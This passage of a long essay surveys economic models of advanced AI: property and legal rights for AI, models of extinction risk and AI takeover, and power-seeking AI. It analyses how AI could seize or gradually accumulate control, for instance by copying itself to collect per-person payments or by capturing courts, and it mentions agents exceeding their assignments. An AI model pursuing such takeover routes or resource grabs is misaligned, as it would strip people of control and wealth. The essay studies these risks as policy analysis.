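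This calculation treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Discounting the future can make attacking better than peace however many bargains are expected, although Salib and Goldstein say that it would, in general, only mean that more bargains are needed. If each side values each bargain at least 0.06 percent less than the one before, even an infinite series is worth no more than 5,000. If the two sides discount the future by 5 percent a year and trade every day, the series is worth about 21,000, and peace is better. If they trade once a week, it is worth about 3,000, and attacking is better. The numbers are only illustrative, as Salib and Goldstein say, but the case for rights depends on frequent trade and patient traders. The patience that keeps an AI system peaceful also leads it to end up with most of the wealth.

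Peace isn't guaranteed even when trade is worth more than war, because each side should still attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think giving AIs rights would help by signaling that people intend to cooperate.

Other writers make simpler versions of the argument. Barnett (*Consider granting AIs freedom*, 2024) writes that AI systems with legal freedoms could pursue their goals openly and would have less reason to deceive us. Guive (*The case for AI property rights*) says that an AI without legal standing "has nothing to lose but its chains." An AI that only wants paperclips could get a job, invest its wages and buy paperclips, and a revolution would put its savings at risk. Guive admits that no bargain would be good enough for AIs with some goals. The same reasoning lies behind the proposal that AI agents should hold assets a court could seize.

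Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less conflict between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where the two groups had long traded. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. In a review of studies of trade and war, about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as found the opposite. However, none of this research involves a trading partner that can copy itself or soon outgrow the other side.

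Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that AGI could raise living standards as much between now and 2100 as they rose between 1800 and 1975, but that the law is an obstacle because it will deny AGI systems property and contract rights. Such rights could well increase output, but whether people would benefit depends on who receives the extra output, as the example of the two economies with identical GDPs shows.

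### What people would have left to sell

Trade can keep the peace between people and AI only if people have something AI wants. Salib and Goldstein concede that trading resources would work only until AI had bought the ones it valued more than people did. After that, trade would depend on human labor.

They think labor could remain valuable even if AI were better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can produce 100 units of research or repair 10 servers, while a person can produce 1 unit of research or repair 2 servers. To repair one server, the AI system gives up 10 units of research, while the person gives up half a unit. If the AI system gives the person 3 units of research per repair, the person gets 6 units an hour instead of 1, and the AI system gains 7 units on each repair. Economists call this comparative advantage. The AI system gains more from this trade as it gets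 better at research.

The gain disappears if working with people is too much trouble. In the example, if the AI system needs six minutes to arrange and check each repair, it loses 10 units of research and might as well do the repair itself. Patel thinks working with people will be a lot of trouble, because future production will be organized around AI systems that work thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow. Trammell agreed, and compared the problem to a chain of tasks in which one badly done step spoils the product. A person's mistakes in one task could then cost more than the person's wage.

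People must also contribute more than it takes to keep them alive. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that keeping people alive might not be worthwhile if energy limited what AI could do and people needed the same energy. They reply that a powerful AI might remove the limit, for instance by building fusion reactors. This is possible, but people's safety would then depend on which resource was scarce.

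### Rich AI, many copies and the courts

Salib and Goldstein accept that AI systems with rights could grow rich and use their money to buy computing power, weapons or influence. In their view, peace is in danger only when victory is worth more to AI than continued trade. In their example, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so each expects 40 percent from fighting and should accept any peaceful division that gives it more.

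If AI's chance of winning in the example rises to 90 percent, AI expects to get 72 percent from a war and people expect 8. An even split, which was safe before, is now worse for AI than fighting, though the gains from future trade would make up some of the difference. So peace may last, but on worse and worse terms for people. Salib and Goldstein would make AI's rights conditional on not using its wealth to become more dangerous to people, which would require a court to judge what a purchase is for.

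Copying causes a different problem. An AI system that splits its money among copies of itself doesn't increase the total, but anything the law grants per person multiplies. Suppose a government divides 1,000 units equally among 100 citizens. If one AI system also qualified and made 899 copies of itself, each share would fall from 10 units to 1, and the AI systems would collect 90 percent of the money. A copy could also borrow money, pass it on to the others and go bankrupt. AXRP's podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) covers how to tell one AI from another and which ones should have rights. Salib and Goldstein avoid part of the difficulty because they think AI systems probably don't need political rights, such as the vote.

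The hardest requirement to guarantee is that AI systems keep obeying the courts. Salib and Goldstein write that people and AI systems can't credibly promise not to capture or destroy the institutions that enforce their contracts. AI systems might also capture these institutions without appearing hostile. Trammell expects the rules that reserve jobs such as judge, juror and legislator for people to be temporary, because societies with more efficient AI-run political systems will probably outcompete the others. AI systems would then decide property disputes between people and AI.

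### Legal personhood in 2026

The law currently treats an AI system as the property of its developer or of another company or person. According to Salib and Goldstein, this means that an AI system can't write an enforceable contract, and that a customer who refuses to pay it faces no penalty. If the customer does pay, the owner can take the money. The owner can also forbid any deal that doesn't benefit the owner, and can break any promise to share the proceeds.

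Idaho passed a law denying AI legal personhood in 2022, and Utah did the same in 2024. As a result, an AI system can't own a bank account in its own name under state law in either place. But a company is a legal person, and denying AI personhood doesn't by itself stop a company's owners from letting AI make all its decisions.

### Control without ownership

AI could therefore control wealth that it doesn't own. A company's shareholders could demand dividends, but they often prefer not to. Patel's example is Mark Zuckerberg, who could spend his fortune but leaves most of it in Meta's stock to pay for more data centers. If AI managers ran such a company and the shareholders never demanded dividends, the company would save as the patient AI in the table does.

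A foundation has no owners who can demand dividends. Trammell and Patel's critics imagine a science foundation that is run by AI trustees and reinvests everything. If it started with 1 percent of all wealth and grew 20 percent a year, it would take the same 53 years to match people whose wealth grows 10 percent a year. US tax law already requires most private foundations to pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year. That would slow the foundation's growth to 15 percent and extend the time to about 103 years, unless it could count its own AI-run research as part of the payout.

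Digital wallets come closest to letting AI own property, because they work without a legal owner. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, explains that banks require a government-issued identity document, while a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that no single company runs, requires only a pair of cryptographic keys, which any software can generate. In practice, whoever holds the private key controls the money, even if a court says someone else owns it. Such payments also suit AI agents, which might pay a tenth of a cent for a single answer from another model. A card processor's minimum fee of 30 cents would be 300 times that price. In Xu's design, AI agents would spend their earnings on computing power and electricity to keep themselves running without human help.

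Xu would replace courts with smart contracts, programs that hold a payment and release it when a condition is met. These work when a computer can check the condition, such as whether someone has done a calculation correctly. They work badly for the bargain in Salib and Goldstein's example, because no program can determine from the ledger whether a vaccine is safe. Xu also proposes that AI agents pledge their reputations in place of collateral, but a lender can't sell a borrower's reputation to recover a loan.

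Xu presents all this as a proposal, and says current AI agents depend on a person who holds the legal identity, bank account or keys. Anthropic's shopkeeping and haggling agents fit that description, since none of the money they handled was their own.

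## Do economic models of AI catastrophe treat AI as an agent?

Property law would matter little if AI killed everyone or took what it wanted, and a few economists have modeled such catastrophes. The best-known model treats AI as a productive technology that carries a risk of extinction, much as steam boilers carried a risk of explosion, and not as an agent. Other models give AI its own goal, and some let it choose whether to seize resources.

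### Extinction as the price of growth

Charles Jones, one of Aghion's co-authors, asks how long a society should use a technology that makes people rich but might kill them all. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes that advanced AI raises consumption by a rate g, set at 10 percent a year, and that each year of use carries a fixed chance d of human extinction. (*American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024.) After T years of use, consumption and the chance of survival are

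$$c = c_0\, e^{gT}, \qquad S = e^{-dT}$$

The society chooses T. One more year of AI is worthwhile as long as

$$d \times v(c) < g$$

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. If d is 1 percent, another year of AI costs 6 percent of a year's consumption in expected loss of life and brings 10 percent more consumption. If d is 2 percent, the cost is 12 percent and the society should stop at once. Jones says that he made up both values of d.

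As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so v rises. With d at 1 percent, they should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ (relative risk aversion), which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
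| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The first two rows differ so much because utility has a ceiling when γ is 2 but not when γ is 1. In Jones's model, life at today's average consumption has a utility of 6 when γ is 2, and unlimited consumption would raise it only to 7. When γ is 1, enough consumption can justify almost any gamble.

Jones also considers a one-time risk that people take when they adopt AI. If AI instantly made consumption infinite and the alternative were no growth, a society with a γ of 2 should accept a risk of up to one in seven. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would deliver about half of that gain anyway, after discounting, so the limit falls to 7.1 percent. If AI also doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit would rise to about 30 percent. Longer lives raise the limit so much because they offset the risk of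 death directly, while the benefit from extra consumption has a ceiling.

People would disagree about these gambles even if they agreed on the odds. In Jones's model, the poor have more to gain from growth and should accept more risk than the rich. He also notes that his method treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, although many people would consider extinction much worse.

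Nothing in the model chooses to cause harm. The value of d would be the same whether the danger came from an AI system with its own goals, a laboratory accident or a war between governments. Either everyone dies in the model or people receive everything AI produces, but its formula could also handle outcomes in between. In the earlier example, AI's own projects cut people's consumption from 70 units to 40. If that loss were permanent, 70 were today's average and γ were 2, it would be as bad as a one-in-eight chance of extinction.

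In a 2025 paper, Jones asked *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* The earlier paper's figures already suggest a large amount. That paper values a typical 40-year-old American's remaining life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent chance of death would be worth $100,000, or two and a half years of consumption. This calculation extrapolates from estimates based on much smaller risks, and most people don't have $100,000 to spare.

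### An AI that maximizes the wrong thing

Growiec, who proposed the division into hardware and software, has worked with the economist Klaus Prettner on a model in which AI does have a goal. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, arrange the possible futures as a tree. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster.) AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task arrives with probability p₁ and takes over the most important decisions with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human well-being with probability p₃. If its goals are sound at first, there is still a probability p₄ that it can't or won't correct them when circumstances change. Together these give

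$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1 p_2 \left[\,1 - (1-p_3)(1-p_4)\,\right]$$

The term in brackets is the chance that AI's goals are wrong from the start or turn out wrong later. If all four probabilities are one half, the total is about 19 percent. The total is nearly the same if AI is certain to arrive, takes over with probability 0.3, is misaligned with probability 0.3 and can't correct itself with probability 0.5. People who agree on p(doom) can therefore disagree about the source of the danger.

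The takeover need not involve force. Growiec and Prettner expect companies to hand decisions to AI because rivals that do so will be faster and cheaper. They also argue that growth of 20 or 30 percent a year is possible only after a takeover, since any decision left to people would slow down everything else. This second claim seems too strong, because a board that met once a year to set general goals would hardly slow the machines down. But most growth models assume without comment that people can automate everything and still direct it, and the argument gives a reason to doubt that.

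After the takeover, AI occupies the place that the household has in a standard growth model. An aligned AI chooses people's consumption C to make their welfare as high as possible. A misaligned AI solves

$$\max \int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\, u(C^\dagger)\, dt \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \dot K = Y - C^\dagger - \delta K$$

Here ρ is the rate at which it discounts the future, K̇ is the growth of the capital stock, and δK is wear. The only change is that C† replaces C. C† might be paperclips, or anything else that doesn't keep people alive. In the small economy where output is 100 and investment 30, the other 70 units would go to paperclips. Output and growth would be the same as before, but people would starve. Ely and Szentes reach a similar outcome with machines that have no goals.

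Growiec and Prettner describe subtler failures too. An AI that valued food but not fresh water might stop spending resources on water. It might misjudge slowly growing side effects, such as pollution. Or it might stop working after people have forgotten how to run the economy themselves. Even an aligned AI would have to decide whose welfare to maximize. It might create a huge population whose lives were barely worth living if it maximized total welfare, or keep the population small if it maximized the average.

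Their main result is that, with a γ of 1.5, society should develop AI that produces 30 percent growth only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. With a γ of 1, the limit would be 45 percent. The lower figure depends heavily on how they value life. Their tables imply that they set today's consumption at about 47,000 times the level at which utility is zero. With a γ of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. If it were worth 6, the same calculation would allow a risk of about 16 percent.

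Their estimate of what society should pay for safety is less sensitive to this choice. With a γ of 1, people should be willing to give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. Using Jones's value of life lowers this only to about 80 percent. At 30 percent growth, people would be back at today's consumption in about seven years, so the figure is less absurd than it sounds.

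AI has a goal in this model, but it never has to outmaneuver anyone, because the takeover happens with probability p₂ and nobody can resist afterward.

### Would a superintelligence build its own rival?

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans lets AI decide whether to pursue power. He starts from Bostrom's story about an AI with the goal of making paperclips, which turns the whole planet into paperclip factories. To model this, he needs an economy in which theft is possible, so he adapts Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's "jungle", where anyone can take everything that a weaker person owns.

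Whether an AI takes everything depends on how many resources it needs to gain power, as well as on its goal. Suppose that 100 people of different strengths hold one unit of resources each, and that the AI must use n²/400 units to become stronger than n of them. Overpowering even the last and strongest person uses about half a unit and yields a whole one, so the AI takes everything and has 75 units left for paperclips. If it had to use n²/100 units instead, it would stop after 50 people, because overpowering the next person would use more than the one unit that person holds.

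Gans then assumes that an AI can become more powerful only by building another AI that specializes in gaining power. The specialist would be stronger than its maker and have a different goal, so it could take the maker's resources as well. A paperclip AI that can get 10 units by trading, but would lose them all to a specialist, is better off trading. The paperclip AI faces the same control problem that people face when they build AI. It can safely build an AI that specializes in research, because a research AI has no power to take anything.

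Gans concludes that such an AI would get its resources only through voluntary trade and therefore couldn't make people worse off. But voluntary trade can make some people worse off. In Korinek's example, people without land lose their livelihoods to cheaper machines although nobody steals anything.

The result about restraint has weak points, most of which Gans raises himself. A superintelligent AI might be better than people at setting the goals of the AIs it builds. Gans replies that a specialist AI that could never be completely sure it had finished its job would keep gathering power to be safe. But an AI might improve itself without creating a separate successor, and so keep its original goal. Gans says his paper can't settle whether this is possible, and that if it is, the takeover becomes possible again. His argument also covers only what an AI would choose to build, and a government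 looking for a military advantage might build the power-seeking AI itself.

*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a market mechanism instead of relying on the AI's restraint. The mechanism compares what an action is worth to one party with what stopping it is worth to everyone else. If another batch of paperclips is worth 5 to the AI and stopping it is worth 1 to each of ten neighbors, the mechanism blocks it. But this works only if the AI obeys the mechanism, and the AI in Gans's jungle obeys only when it is too weak to do otherwise.

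### When strength decides who gets what

Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that economists and AI researchers both describe a rational agent as one that maximizes expected utility, weighting how good each outcome is by how likely it is. The theory has a known flaw when the stakes are enormous. Suppose a mugger without a weapon promises to bring you $1 million tomorrow if you hand over the $10 in your wallet. By expected value, you should agree if the chance that he will keep his word is above 1 in 100,000. One remedy is to cap utility, as Jones's model does when γ is above 1.

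Naudé wrote in November 2022 that AI systems of this kind were confined to narrow, well-defined problems. He called existential risk from AI science fiction, though he urged economists to study it. The agents that went far beyond their assignments in 2026 weren't confined in this way, so his reassurance now looks weak. He also lists strategic questions for economists about extraterrestrial AI: whether to contact it, whether to fight or cooperate with it, and how to deter it from attacking. The last two apply equally to AI on Earth.

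Economists can't answer these questions with models of trade, because those models assume that property is secure. The assumption makes sense while courts and police are much stronger than any trader. It also keeps the models simple, since prices determine who gets what. If a trader could overpower the police, its share would depend on its strength as well as on what it had to sell.

Economists who study conflict often describe this with a contest function. If people put H units of resources into weapons and AI puts in M, people's share of output is

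$$\frac{H}{H + eM}$$

where e measures how much more effective a unit of weapons is in AI's hands. Suppose that each side starts with 100 units and can use them for weapons or for production, one unit of resources making one unit of output. Each side chooses the amount of weapons that gets it the most, given what the other does.

| | People's weapons | AI's weapons | People get | AI gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
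| Secure property | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Equally effective (e = 1) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| e = 4 | 67 | 33 | 33 | 67 |
| e = 9 | 75 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| e = 100 | 91 | 9 | 9 | 91 |

Even when AI and people are equally matched, half of all resources go into weapons. As AI gets better at fighting, people spend more on defense and keep less. People are only partly protected if AI starts with few resources. If AI had 10 units of resources and people had 190, with equally effective weapons, AI would put everything into weapons and end up with 22 percent of output.

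Both sides would do better to settle, as Salib and Goldstein argue, but the terms would depend on their relative strength. When e is 9, people should accept any offer above 25 units, even though they contribute half of the resources. The example can't represent extinction, because the formula always leaves people something.

### Losing influence without a fight

People might also lose control without anyone taking it from them. Growiec and Prettner include "gradual disempowerment" among their existential risks, citing a 2025 paper that Kulveit, the critic of Trammell and Patel's essay, wrote with several colleagues. Growiec and Prettner group it with the dangers that build up slowly as people lose their purpose and social ties in an automated world. Humanity would survive but permanently lose the ability to shape its future.

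*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a similar decline in which AI never acts for itself. Carvalho says the pressing problem is "Humans vs Humans". Throughout history, the powerful have needed other people as workers and soldiers. Suppose an elite receives 40 percent of a country's output and pays for its schools. A school that costs 10 and raises workers' output by 30 brings the elite 12, a net gain of 2. If machines do most of the work and the school adds only 5, the elite loses 8. Carvalho expects elites to lose interest in public education for this sort of reason, and to have no incentive to support a universal basic income.

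Carvalho describes two other processes that could make matters worse. A few AI companies might absorb much of the world economy and merge with their governments' security services. And people who expect to lose to AI might stop learning difficult skills, causing human productivity to collapse. He thinks GDP could then shrink dramatically, whereas Growiec and Prettner expect explosive growth after a takeover. His closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. He presents all this as an unlikely extreme.

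One objection is that other companies would prevent such concentration by cheaply imitating the leaders. Carvalho accepts that the first of his three processes depends on barriers to competition, but says the other two don't. Another objection is that states also support people they don't need, as democracies do when they pay pensions to millions of people who will never work again. But pensioners live among workers on whom the state still depends, and many of those workers have parents who draw pensions. We don't know how generous a state would be if it needed almost nobody.

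Carvalho proposes competition policy and changes to political institutions. These might work against companies, but they would do little about the drift Kulveit described in his comment on the essay, where AI systems end up with the capital because they invest better than people.

### Which policy questions can each model answer?

| How the model represents AI | Questions it can help with | Questions it can't answer |
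|---|---|---|
| A technology with a fixed risk | Is faster growth worth a given chance of extinction? | What determines the risk, and would AI resist attempts to reduce it? |
| A planner in charge after a takeover | How much should people spend to get its goals right beforehand? | How could people prevent the takeover? |
| A player that can build other AI | Under what conditions would AI avoid seeking power? | How likely are those conditions? |
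| A rival in a contest | How much would people spend on defense, and what would they keep? | Would AI want to fight at all? |
| A tool of a small elite | Should governments limit the size of AI companies? | What if AI stops obeying its owners? |

The effect of banning AI from owning property depends on the model. In Jones's model, a ban would make no difference because AI never owns anything. In Growiec and Prettner's, it would come too late if AI had already taken over. Gans suggests that a ban might enforce itself, since an AI could lose more than it gained by undermining property rights. In the contest model, a ban would help only if it also kept AI from controlling resources that legally belonged to others. In Carvalho's scenario, it would change nothing because the people he worries about already own the AI.

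## Does the convention lead economists to underrate AI risk?

Some critics suspect that many economists whose models give AI no goals don't recognize what the models leave out, though an economist can use such a model knowing its limits. The critics argue that economists who get used to calling AI "capital" stop asking what it might want or take, and so underestimate the danger. One of several strong replies is that most economists don't expect AI to become capable enough to pose that danger soon.

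### How a word could hide a danger

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that treating AI as capital leads economists to underrate its risks. By AGI he means chips, software and robots that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding a company and running it for years. Economists classify it as capital because it isn't flesh and blood, but it would learn new skills and find new things to do, as workers and entrepreneurs do. Byrnes thinks that people who have watched films about robots, or read about colonialism, ask sensible questions about AGI, such as what its motives are, who would win a fight, and whether it would stay friendly once it was stronger. In his view, economics students learn instead to think of it as something like an injection-molding machine, which has no motives to worry about.

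He also blames other habits, such as expecting markets to settle into equilibrium. Economists teach that the amount of work isn't fixed, so the value of AGI labor could hold up as AGI multiplied. They also know that goods get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. If an AGI worker always earns 100 a year, the first batch costs 80 each to build, and every doubling of the number built cuts the cost by a fifth, then after ten doublings an AGI worker costs less than 9. Building more becomes more and more profitable, and the market never reaches a price at which expansion stops.

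This part of the charge seems weak. A market can clear every day and still grow explosively, and the formula Y = AK + BL, which treats AI as ordinary capital, already describes machines that build more machines without limit. Scarce land or energy could stop the expansion, as in Korinek's example. Byrnes replies that AGI could redesign products to avoid scarce materials, and points out that the human brain runs on little more than sugar, water and oxygen.

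Byrnes's argument about trade is stronger. Economics courses teach that people do better by trading than by living in isolation, but people can sometimes gain more by robbery than by either. Models of the whole economy rarely include robbery, so students who have seen only such models have had little practice in asking when a powerful trader would rob instead.

Byrnes also offers an explanation of why economists who hear about AGI often change the subject. They have learned that certain things don't happen in real economies, but AGI as he defines it would make some of them happen. He says that many economists therefore conclude that AGI makes no sense, or assume that the speaker means something weaker. He thinks they should instead conclude that what they learned about past economies doesn't apply to AGI.

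Jan Kulveit, who criticized Trammell and Patel's essay, extended his objection in 2026 to most work on the economy after AGI. A model reduces the world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. The equations are usually right, and the hard part is choosing what to leave out. Kulveit says that economists carry over simplifications that work for people, such as secure property and stable preferences, without checking whether they would still hold after AGI. He would like economists to state, for every such model, whether AIs are agents, whether they consume, whether they own capital, and what kind of government goes with the economy described.

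To show how much can go wrong, he imagines an analysis that takes ten crucial points for granted and has a 60 percent chance of being right about each. All ten hold with a probability of

$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$$

or 0.6 percent. This exaggerates the problem if the points are connected. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, for example, they would probably also respect property and leave people's income alone. If all ten stood or fell together, the chance would be 60 percent. The number also depends heavily on the 60 percent, since ten independent assumptions that were each 95 percent likely would all hold 60 percent of the time. Still, an author who never lists the assumptions can't tell readers which of these cases applies.

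Kulveit's complaint about presentation may matter more in practice. An economist can prove a narrow result in a paper, then describe it in a blog post or interview as what will happen. Far more people read the summary than the paper that states the conditions.

### What journals will print

Growiec, whose work with Prettner models AI as having its own goal, gives another reason the assumptions persist. He reports that economists have great trouble publishing academic papers on transformative AI because reviewers dislike unfamiliar setups and editors are cautious. A paper that makes a small change to an established model is much easier to publish, although he thinks the result will often be irrelevant or misleading.

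Growiec has a stake in this question because he invented one of the unfamiliar setups, the division into hardware and software. The little evidence beyond his own experience is ambiguous. Korinek's 2018 model of artificially intelligent agents apparently never came out in full, though economists abandon papers for many reasons. Jones did publish a model of human extinction in a leading journal, but he built it from a household, a growth rate and a fixed risk, which any reviewer would recognize. This suggests that journals accept alarming conclusions more readily than unfamiliar assumptions.

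If Growiec is right, published models make economists look less worried about AI than they are, because an economist who models AI as capital to satisfy reviewers may think quite differently in private. But Growiec's impression from private conversations is that his colleagues typically assume, without saying so, that AI will always be an ordinary tool.

### Do economists simply doubt that AGI is near?

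The simplest defense of economists is that they disagree with Byrnes about the technology. An economist who expects AI to remain a better kind of software has no reason to model its motives. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) attribute the huge range of growth forecasts mostly to this disagreement. AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't, and the lowest forecasts consider only models about as capable as GPT-4. The paper also reports the view of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that economists would think harder about AGI if they believed it was as close as AI scientists do.

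Byrnes accepts this defense from economists who say openly that AGI would change everything but that they don't expect it. He objects when they treat their doubt as obvious, since it means siding with some AI experts against others on a technical question outside economics. He also doubts that timing explains much, because people routinely plan for the climate of 2050 or 2100, and someone who expected superintelligence within 50 years would hardly ignore it.

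In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested whether economists and AI experts disagree mainly about the technology. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 forecasters with outstanding records, and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030, and forecast the economy in each case. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, at human cost and reliability, and robots can work in any home or factory.

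The economists gave the rapid case a 14 percent chance on average, so they don't dismiss it. But they expected it to have surprisingly small effects. The next table gives the median forecasts for around 2050.

| | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth, all things considered | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Yearly growth if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Share of adults in the labor force if progress is rapid | 55% | 54% |
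| Labor's share of income if progress is rapid | 45% | 40% |

For comparison, labor's share in the survey's baseline for 2025 was about 55 percent.

Karger and colleagues conclude that the experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. Only about 5 percent of the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 comes from differences between the scenarios. Simple arithmetic gives about the same figure. If a scenario with probability p raises growth by Δ points, the variance it contributes is

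$$p\,(1-p)\,\Delta^2$$

With p at 0.14 and Δ at about 1 point, the variance between scenarios is 0.12, out of a total of about 2.2. The share is small because economists expect rapid progress to add only about one point of growth. If they expected it to add ten points, the variance between scenarios would be 12 and would account for most of the total. The method also counts any growth above 10 percent a year as 10 percent, which reduces the influence of the few people who expect explosive growth.

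The forecasts count against the claim that the word "capital" makes economists complacent. The economists in the survey expect far less growth, and a much smaller fall in labor's share, than economic models of full automation predict, even though those models treat AI as capital. Part of the gap is justified, because "most tasks" is not all tasks, and a few remaining bottlenecks can hold growth down. But in their written explanations, the economists mainly appealed to history. They cited the decades that electricity and computers took to spread, an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. These are reasons to doubt rapid change of any kind, and they would apply equally to a model in which AI had goals.

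The AI experts, most of whom presumably have no training as economists, were only somewhat bolder. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement within each group was larger than the differences between groups. If economics courses strongly affected how people think about AI, we would expect a wider gap. But the sample is weak. About 3 percent of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from the list of famous ones.

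### Tyler Cowen's backyard

Cowen is an awkward case for the critics because he rejects the convention but is not alarmed about AI. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he says that AI is partly an increase in labor and capital and partly an improvement in productivity, and that none of these defines it well. He compares it to Star Trek technology that lands in our backyard and that we have to learn to combine with everything else people do. He says his views don't come from pessimism about AI's abilities, and he guesses that AI will raise annual growth by half a percentage point.

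Cowen's main reason is that people hold the machines back. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the US drug regulator would still have to approve them one by one. He also relies on the "O-ring" model, in which the weakest part of a process limits the whole. For example, suppose a product works only if ten steps all go right. If people get each step right 90 percent of the time, the product works 35 percent of the time. If AI does nine steps perfectly and a person does the last, it works 90 percent of the time, and a still better AI adds nothing. In Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), Cowen argues more generally that the stronger AI is, the more the weaknesses of the other inputs bind.

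These are good reasons to expect slow growth but weaker reasons to expect safety, since AI systems could gain a great deal of influence even in an economy that grew by 3 percent a year. Cowen drops the word "capital" but keeps part of the assumption behind it, that people decide how to fit the new technology into their institutions. But a firm whose last human step caps its quality at 90 percent has a strong reason to automate that step too. Growiec and Prettner expect competition to push decisions toward AI for much the same reason. So they disagree with Cowen about how long people will remain part of the process.

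Cowen also appeals to markets, writing in February 2025 that investors were not pricing in a rapid transformation. He has challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. The newsletter Slow Boring replied that the investment advice its author had received from such people was mostly optimistic, such as to buy Nvidia shares.

Someone who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and a 90 percent chance of tripling the value of AI companies should buy their shares, because the shares lose their value only if everyone is dead. Share prices are therefore weak evidence of the risk of extinction. Interest rates should be better evidence, because a lender who saw a 2 percent chance each year that nobody would be alive to collect would want about two percentage points of extra interest. But so few investors may have thought about this risk that even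 interest rates would mostly reflect their inattention.

### Which conclusions actually fail?

Another researcher, who shared much of Kulveit's outlook, was disappointed that he had not shown a model whose conclusion becomes false once AI consumes goods or influences what people want. Forecasts of explosive growth and a shrinking labor share seem to hold even then. Kulveit answered that he hadn't wanted to dissect individual papers. He put the chance that the central assumptions hold at about 1 in 1,000 for Acemoglu's forecast and 1 in 100 for Trammell and Patel's essay, but he gave no calculation, so the numbers only indicate how strongly he disagrees.

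The objection is partly right, since the two economies with identical GDPs also grew equally fast. But in the one where AI had projects of its own, it was wrong to conclude that people consume what the economy produces, as economists do whenever they treat growth as a gain for households. The errors are in claims about who benefits and in policies that depend on those claims, such as a consumption tax to support people who have lost their jobs.

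Kulveit's best example concerns comparative advantage, which some economists cite to reassure people that they will always have work. Suppose anyone can run another copy of the AI system from the earlier example for 10 cents an hour in chips and power. The system repairs ten servers an hour, so each repair costs 1 cent, and a person who can repair two servers an hour earns at most 2 cents an hour. The theory still holds, but nobody can live on that wage, and dealing with a person could easily cost more than 2 cents an hour.

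If chips are scarce, a new copy takes them away from valuable research, so the person's work is worth more. The reassurance depends on this scarcity, as it does in Restrepo's model. The mistake Kulveit identifies is treating AI as a worker with limited hours when discussing wages, but as equipment that anyone can duplicate when discussing growth. An economist who consistently treated AI as capital would avoid this mistake and reach a gloomier conclusion about wages.

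Some defenders of the convention say that economics has already blurred the line between labor and capital. Economists use the term "human capital" for skills and education, which people accumulate and which earn a return, as machines do. A surgeon's training, for example, is an investment in someone with her own goals, so economists already have practice with capital that can't be separated from a thinking person. But the surgeon owns her skills, so she both decides how to use them and collects the income. When an AI acts on its own, it makes those decisions while its owner collects the income, and the theory of human capital doesn't cover that case.

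### The case for keeping the convention

The convention matches current law and the way statisticians record AI. An economist who added a term for AI's own spending to a model of the United States in 2026 would have to set it close to zero or make up a number. One participant in the debate over Byrnes's argument put the burden of proof on those who want to change the models. He suggested that conventional economics may be the most convenient approach if it is hard to show that AI systems spend money independently of their owners.

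This rule is sensible for measuring the current economy but less suitable for preparing for AGI, because clear evidence of independent spending might come too late for remedies such as Korinek and Lockwood's tax on AGI.

Models that treat AI as capital also make testable predictions. If US productivity grows much faster than Acemoglu expects over his ten years, everyone will be able to see it. Models of catastrophe are harder to test. Jones invented the yearly risk of extinction in his model, and nobody can check Growiec and Prettner's probability of a takeover until it is too late to be useful. Trammell and Korinek mention that AI could transform the geopolitical balance of power and practically anything else, but they limit their survey to growth, wages and the labor share because these are among the clearest and best-studied effects. They say what they are leaving out, as Kulveit asks,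 but if every economist made the same reasonable choice, nobody would study the other effects.

Calling AI property also keeps responsibility with people. If a bank's software rejects applicants because of their race, the bank can't excuse itself by saying that the software decided. Economists who described the software as an independent party might unintentionally make that excuse sound better. They can avoid this by treating the software as the bank's agent, in the contract theory sense, while holding the bank liable for what the software does.

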